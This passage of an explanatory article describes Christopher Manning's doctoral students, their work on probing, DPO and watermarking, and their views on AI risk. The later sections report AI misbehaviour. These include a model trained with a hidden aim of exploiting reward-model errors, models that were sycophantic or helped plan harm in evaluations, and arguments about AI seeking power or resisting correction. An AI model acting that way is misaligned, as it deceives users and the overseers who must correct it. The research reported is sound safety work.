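d(i, j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Here h_i and h_j are the vectors of two words. The probe subtracts one from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds the squares of the resulting numbers. If the product for "chef" and "was" is (0.6, 0.8), the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which is the correct number of links. For "store" and "was", a product of (2, 0) would give the correct number, 4.

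Training adjusts B, a single table used for all sentences, to bring the squared distances close to the link counts in hand-parsed newspaper text. BERT stays fixed. For a new sentence, the program computes the distance between every pair of words and finds the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

These trees contained 82.5% of the correct links for the larger version of BERT, and 77.0% for ELMo, an earlier pretrained model that uses recurrent networks. Linking each word to the next gave 48.9%. The best baseline, a recurrent layer with random weights on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, gave 59.8%. B could shrink BERT's 1,024 numbers per word to 64 or 128 with no real loss. A second probe, which estimated each word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector, found the main word of the sentence 90.1% of the time.

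Any probe trains on labelled examples, so it might learn the task itself and use the model's vectors only to identify the words. The baselines' poor results are some evidence that the structural probe did not do this. Hewitt and Liang (2019) then proposed a more general check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

They started with a normal task, labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a preposition, for instance. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

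A simple linear probe on ELMo got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn nonsense labels almost as well. Cutting the extra layer to 10 units left accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Hewitt and Liang ran these tests on standard classifiers, not on the structural probe. Their work was runner-up for best paper at EMNLP, a major NLP conference.

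Control tasks can give misleading results too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts the pretrained model itself for the answers. The probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although other experiments had suggested the opposite. A strong enough pretrained model may be able to learn random labels by itself, so a high control score isn't always due to the probe.

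Both ideas are still in use. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested structural probes on BERT and two newer models, Mistral and Llama 2. The probes did far better than the baselines, but they were biased towards linking nearby words. Putting three words between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points. For the most deeply nested links, the probes did no better than the raw vectors. The claim that BERT-like models contain whole parse trees therefore looks too strong, although they clearly contain a good deal of grammar.

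Control tasks have spread beyond grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a way to check what a probe's accuracy means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the check to probes of the internal states of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 during step-by-step reasoning. These probes might have detected only how far along the reasoning a state came from, but all 50 of the main probes did better than controls trained on labels shuffled within each position. Hewitt acknowledges in his explanation that even a selective probe shows only that it can extract the information, not that the model uses it.

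### Mitchell and direct preference optimization

A pretrained model continues text, and the likeliest continuation of a question may be a common misconception. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to steer the model towards answers that people prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its usual three stages:

1. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model.
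2. The reference model writes pairs of answers, and people choose the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable.

The third stage needs a restraint. The reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from, and a language model that drifts too far may end up repeating a few high-scoring answers. So the goal of training is to maximise

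E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r for answers y to prompts x. The second measures how far the probabilities of the model, π, have moved from those of the reference model, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for this movement. This works, but it is complicated and often unstable, and the model must keep generating answers throughout training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. It starts from a known result about the best possible model for a given reward:

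π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. Z(x) is the total needed to make the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the formula also works in reverse, giving the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

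RLHF usually assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer w to answer l is σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. This depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. Replacing π* with the model in training, π, gives a loss that a computer can calculate directly:

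Loss = −log σ(β log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)))

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as probable. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.57, the loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

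They tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's version to a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. When the same models summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles, which they had not trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

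The evidence on dialogue was weaker. The ready-made PPO model they tried did no better than its untuned base, so they compared DPO with a method that generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better with far less computation. GPT-4's ratings also changed with the wording of its instructions, although they matched people's ratings about as often as people's ratings matched each other.

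Rafailov, Sharma and Mitchell contributed equally to DPO, but only Mitchell is on Manning's list of doctoral students. Rafailov, who had a different adviser, derived the loss at the centre of DPO and proved its properties. Sharma organised much of the experimental work and led the training for two of the three tasks. Mitchell wrote the first working version, ran the first experiments and the human study, and wrote most of the text. Chelsea Finn, Manning and Stefano Ermon supervised the work.

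The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents DPO as a way to avoid training a reward model, which is hard to do well and can spoil later training if done badly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training much simpler and more stable.

Its loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can reduce the loss while making the preferred answer less probable. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1, 0.55, even though the preferred answer has lost almost two thirds of its probability. This happens in practice. In 2024 Noam Razin and colleagues, including Danqi Chen, found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" much more probable. In one of their tests, training a Llama 3 model on examples where the preferred answer was a refusal cut the rate at which it refused unsafe requests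 from 74% to 33%.

Reinforcement learning has also performed better than the first experiments suggested. In 2024, Hamish Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI found that PPO, a reinforcement learning method, outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. One plausible reason is that PPO gets feedback on the model's new answers, while standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. Many developers now use DPO as one of several training stages. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024, and the Allen Institute trained its Olmo 3 reasoning models in 2025 first with DPO and then with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

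## Where did his students go, and do they share his view of AI risk?

Six of the eight students went to companies that build AI, and two are university professors. The table gives each person's post and the year of the latest evidence for it.

| Student | Post | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Socher | Chief executive of Recursive Superintelligence and You.com | 2026 |
| Sam Bowman | Alignment researcher at Anthropic, on leave from New York University | 2026 |
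| Minh-Thang Luong | Principal scientist at Google DeepMind | 2026 |
| Danqi Chen | Associate professor at Princeton University | 2026 |
| John Hewitt | Assistant professor at Columbia University | 2025 |
| Eric Mitchell | Researcher at OpenAI | 2025 |
| Abigail See | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | 2024 |
| Kevin Clark | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | 2023 |

### What they worked on next

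Socher sold his first company, MetaMind, to the software maker Salesforce in 2016 and became its chief scientist. His group there trained one network on ten language tasks by treating every task as a question about a text. To get a translation, for example, the user gives the network a sentence and asks what it is in German. Socher told Thought Economics that reviewers rejected the paper on this work, but that OpenAI's researchers cited it in their early GPT work. He later founded You.com, a search engine that now supplies search results to other companies' language models.

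His newest company, Recursive Superintelligence, aims to build AI that improves itself with far less human help than other developers use. It launched publicly in May 2026, according to Brandom's *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026). In *Recursive Superintelligence*, GV, one of the company's investors, puts its early funding at $650 million and its value at $4.65 billion.

Luong moved from translation to mathematics. He co-wrote the 2024 paper on AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggests extra points and lines for a geometry problem and a conventional program derives the proof. He then led the team behind Gemini Deep Think, according to Lam (2025) in *Vietnamese researcher at Google recounts 'four magical days'*. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students,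 and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Google's 2024 entry needed the problems in a formal language that a computer can check, but Deep Think worked in ordinary English. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) report in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* that mathematicians and scientists were using it on research problems by February 2026.

Chen co-leads Princeton's NLP group and spent the academic year 2025–26 at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to Chen's page, *Danqi Chen*. In 2024 she, Yu Meng and Mengzhou Xia published SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, which Mitchell had helped to develop. SimPO drops DPO's reference model and scores an answer y to a prompt x by its average log-probability per token:

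r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y|x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Without dividing by |y|, longer answers would score worse because their scores combine more probabilities multiplied together. SimPO also requires the preferred answer to outscore the other by a set margin. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers to users' requests, SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points.

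Hewitt still studies what goes on inside models, but with a different tool from his probes. In two 2025 papers, he, Been Kim and colleagues taught models new words. They added one invented word to the vocabulary and trained only its vector, using examples of the behaviour it should stand for, such as very short answers or flattery. Putting the word in a prompt turns that behaviour on, and the model otherwise behaves as before because nothing else in it has changed.

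The researchers can also ask the model what the word means. To test the explanation, they replace the word in the prompt with it and measure whether the behaviour still appears. Some explanations passed even though they contained terms that a person would find unrelated to the behaviour. A model's description of itself can therefore be accurate enough to control it but still hard for people to understand.

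See co-wrote the 2024 paper on SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's hidden watermark for generated text. The model uses its usual probabilities to draw several candidates for the next word, then enters them in a knockout tournament. A secret key gives each candidate a pseudo-random score, and the higher score wins each match. Over a long passage, the chosen words score higher than they would by chance, and someone with the key can detect the difference. In a trial on about 20 million Gemini answers, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. The watermark is harder to detect in short texts, and rewording weakens it.

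Clark worked on image generators at Google DeepMind. In 2023 he and three colleagues trained them by passing a reward signal back through the steps that produce the picture, a more direct method than trial and error. Mitchell joined OpenAI in 2024 and is listed as an author of the report on o1, the company's first reasoning model.

### Students of students

Dan Klein, who finished with Manning in 2005, became a professor at Berkeley. His doctoral students there included Slav Petrov, later a research leader at Google, and Jacob Andreas, now a professor at MIT. Klein also advised Percy Liang, jointly with the statistician Michael Jordan. Liang became a professor at Stanford and founded its Center for Research on Foundation Models, which compares large models on common tests. He also wrote the paper on control tasks with Hewitt, so Hewitt, one of Manning's later students, learned partly from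 a student of Klein's.

Kristina Toutanova, who also finished in 2005, co-wrote the BERT paper at Google in 2018. Hewitt probed BERT, Clark tried to train a better model with less compute, and CS224N's students built a small version of it. It is hard to tell how much of this traces back to Manning. Toutanova's 2005 thesis was about statistical models, and BERT's design came from the Transformer, which other Google researchers had invented. She was also listed last of the paper's four authors, and Jacob Devlin was listed first.

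### Manning's view of the risks

In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Manning gave his own view in a Twitter post that June. He described two loud groups. One talked about existential risk while developing AI at full speed, and he thought this talk created hype and drew attention away from real harms. The other saw dangers everywhere and advised people not to use AI. He argued that most people in the field belonged to a quieter middle group, which expected large benefits and thought careful engineering and regulation could limit the harms, as they had with cars and planes.

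In *Existential Risk?* (2023), Ng, Socher's co-adviser, cited Manning's post in support of his own doubts that AI could cause extinction. He said he struggled to see how it could, but planned to talk to people who thought it could.

Manning objected mainly to the timing of regulation. According to the Australian Financial Review's *This Aussie Professor is an AI Legend. ChatGPT Shocked Even Him*, he expected a boom in misinformation but warned regulators against acting too early and stifling innovation. That is compatible with his post, in which he included regulation among the remedies.

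By 2025 he was putting more weight on economic harm. According to a listener's notes on his talk at a workshop on language model safety, he called social instability a serious risk and the one the field discussed least. He argued that AI lets capital replace labour, and that if owners then earn more and workers less, wealth concentrates, which could cause unrest and violence. He still treated the extinction scenarios as close to science fiction. He expected no sudden "singularity", or runaway improvement, in this decade or the next, and thought one might never come.

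If AI improves gradually over decades, people can find and correct its faults, as they did with cars, but that comparison is much weaker if AI improves faster than people can test it. Luong's systems went from school geometry to research problems in about two years. This is evidence against the slower forecast, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't establish whether such systems would be dangerous.

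### Bowman's case for taking catastrophe seriously

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman argued that NLP researchers had reacted to hype by making AI sound weaker than it was. Many still cited a 2017 study in which added distracting sentences fooled question-answering systems. The best system in that study scored 39 out of 100 on the altered questions, but a 2019 model scored 69. Bowman also randomly sampled ten 2021 conference papers that analysed pretrained models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT.

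He was equally wary of tests made up of questions a particular model had got wrong. A low score on such a test partly reflects how the questions were chosen. Careful people disagree about some answers, so in principle someone could build a test of this kind on which a careful person scores zero.

Some researchers may play down a system's abilities, hoping that companies will not deploy it. Bowman thought this would backfire, because a company that sees the system working will stop trusting those researchers, even when they correctly warn of bias. People who underrate today's models will also start preparing too late for future systems.

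He then gave four reasons for concern about highly capable AI:

- The companies or governments that build it first could become too powerful for anyone to hold to account.
- Developers may give a system the wrong goal, or it may learn a slightly different goal from the intended one.
- A system with almost any goal has a reason to seek money, computing power or influence, since these help it succeed.
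- People may be unable to see that a system is unsafe, and will want to use it anyway because it is useful.

Bowman did not consider any of these arguments conclusive, but said that all had survived straightforward attempts to refute them. He concluded that NLP researchers, who had seldom engaged with the question, should do so whether or not the fears are justified. If the fears are justified, researchers should put more effort into safety and less into scale. If they are mistaken, specialists in language models are well placed to show why, and could prevent wasted money and bad regulation.

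This is a strong reply to people who ignore the subject, but a weaker one to Manning, who has engaged with it and disagrees. He and Bowman disagree about the second and third reasons. Manning treats AI as a technology whose faults engineers can fix as they appear. Bowman worries that a capable system could have a fault nobody notices, and could act in ways that make it harder to correct.

He now works on that problem full time. According to his profile at MATS, a research training programme, he leads a group at Anthropic that works on AI alignment and welfare, with a focus on evaluation. Two projects from 2025 are examples of this work. In the first, Bowman and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed would wrongly earn high scores from the systems that grade answers, such as putting chocolate in unsuitable recipes. Four teams then tried to discover this hidden aim.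 The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The experiment supports Bowman's worry about hidden faults, although the researchers had planted this one themselves.

In the second, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Bowman was the lead author of Anthropic's report, which found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users plan serious harm. All the models except o3 were sometimes sycophantic.

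### What other NLP researchers thought in 2022

One comparison for Manning's claim about a quiet majority is a survey that Bowman helped run a year earlier, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). The survey received 480 complete responses in May and June 2022. It reported results for the 327 respondents who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion. The percentages include weak agreement and leave out people who did not take a side.

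| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| NLP research will have a positive impact in future | 87% |
| AI could plausibly transform society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| Artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

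These figures support Manning's view that most researchers did not share the fear of catastrophe, and his caution about regulation was also common. But the 36% who thought a catastrophe was plausible are far too many to call a loud fringe. Many of them were also optimists, since 23% of all respondents thought both that NLP would do good overall and that a catastrophe was plausible.

The survey question does not quite match the later argument about extinction, because a nuclear war could leave survivors and calling something plausible is much weaker than expecting it. Some respondents found the question too strong and would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war. Others objected to describing AI as making decisions at all.

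The sample is a larger problem. With 327 respondents, the 36% figure has a margin of error of about five points, and the respondents were not typical. Americans made up 58% of them, compared with 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter. If people worried about AI were more likely to respond, the true figure was lower. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what researchers think now.

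### Socher's argument from many superintelligences

Socher is closer to Manning on extinction risk but expects much faster progress. Lashinsky (2017) reported in *Why At Least One AI Expert Isn’t Worried About AI taking Over* that Socher was already unworried about an AI takeover, though he expected AI to change a great deal. He now hopes to build a superintelligence himself, and argues that having several of them would push the risk of catastrophe towards zero.

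Socher told Thought Economics that AI could remove the attacker's usual advantage of needing to succeed only once. If a system has a fixed number of weak points and AI makes each one ever cheaper to test, defenders can eventually afford to try every attack on themselves first and repair what they find. Testing 10,000 weak points costs $10 million at $1,000 each, but only $10,000 at $1 each. He also expects defenders to have more resources, since more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. If AI could design a perfect virus, he says, he would use it to design a vaccine against all such viruses.

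Repair is the weak step, because finding a flaw in software can take seconds, but fixing it on millions of machines takes longer. Similarly, a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people before the virus arrives. There may also be too many weak points to manage. In his 2025 talk, Manning stressed how many ways attackers can combine tricks against a language model, and doubted that developers could ever block them all.

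Socher also assumes that the defenders' AI does what they want, which Bowman disputes. They disagree directly about a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything on Earth into them. Socher calls it silly, because an intelligent system would know to stop when nobody wanted more paperclips. Bowman also finds the story unrealistic but defends its point that almost any goal conflicts with human needs if a capable enough system pursues nothing else. Such a system would keep making paperclips even if it knew that nobody wanted more.

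Socher's co-founder Jeff Clune has a different view. He says he has lost sleep over the dangers of self-improving AI, and he calls them "tremendous" in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*.

All three have a financial or professional interest in the subject. Socher runs an AI company and co-founded AIX Ventures, a fund that invests in other AI companies and in which Manning has been a partner. Bowman works for a company that sells AI and presents itself as careful about safety. These interests are a reason to judge the three men's arguments separately from their standing, but they do not show that any of them is insincere.

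Of the eight, only Socher and Bowman have argued their positions on catastrophe at length. The others' jobs are poor evidence of their opinions. Hewitt could work on understanding models, and See on watermarks, whether or not they fear extinction.

### How much credit belongs to an adviser?

Eight successful careers suggest that Manning is a good adviser, but Stanford also chose unusually able students. Chen had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics before university. Luong had ranked eighth in Vietnam in mathematics at school, according to the National University of Singapore, where he took his first degree. Both might have done well with another adviser. The eight were also selected from 34 because their work became well known, so their careers are weak evidence of how his students usually fare.

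Supervision was often shared, too. On his own page, Bowman names Christopher Potts before Manning. The Stanford NLP Group lists no co-adviser for Mitchell or Hewitt, but Mitchell has described himself as advised by both Chelsea Finn and Manning, and Hewitt has named Liang as well as Manning. Socher traces his central idea to Ng's circle. He told Thought Economics that he saw statistical researchers spend most of their programming time designing features by hand, heard that Ng and others were getting networks to learn features from images, and decided to try the same with language. Manning didn't supply the idea, but he supervised a student who wanted to pursue it when most of the field was sceptical, and that may have mattered a great deal.

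The group around them also mattered. The Stanford NLP Group describes a culture of mentoring at every level, with students from linguistics, psychology and engineering working together. It credits Dan Jurafsky, another Stanford professor, with the central role in maintaining that culture in recent years. Manning founded the group, so he deserves some credit for the culture even where someone else did the mentoring.

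A fair test would compare his students with equally promising ones who had other advisers. Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi made a similar comparison across the sciences in 2020. They matched students of future prizewinners with students of advisers who had looked similar up to then, and found the first group two to four times as likely to win prizes. Matching can't remove every difference in talent, but the result makes it more plausible that advisers have an effect. The students who did best had also moved away from their advisers' topics. Bowman's move from sentence meaning to AI safety and Luong's from translation to mathematics fit that pattern.
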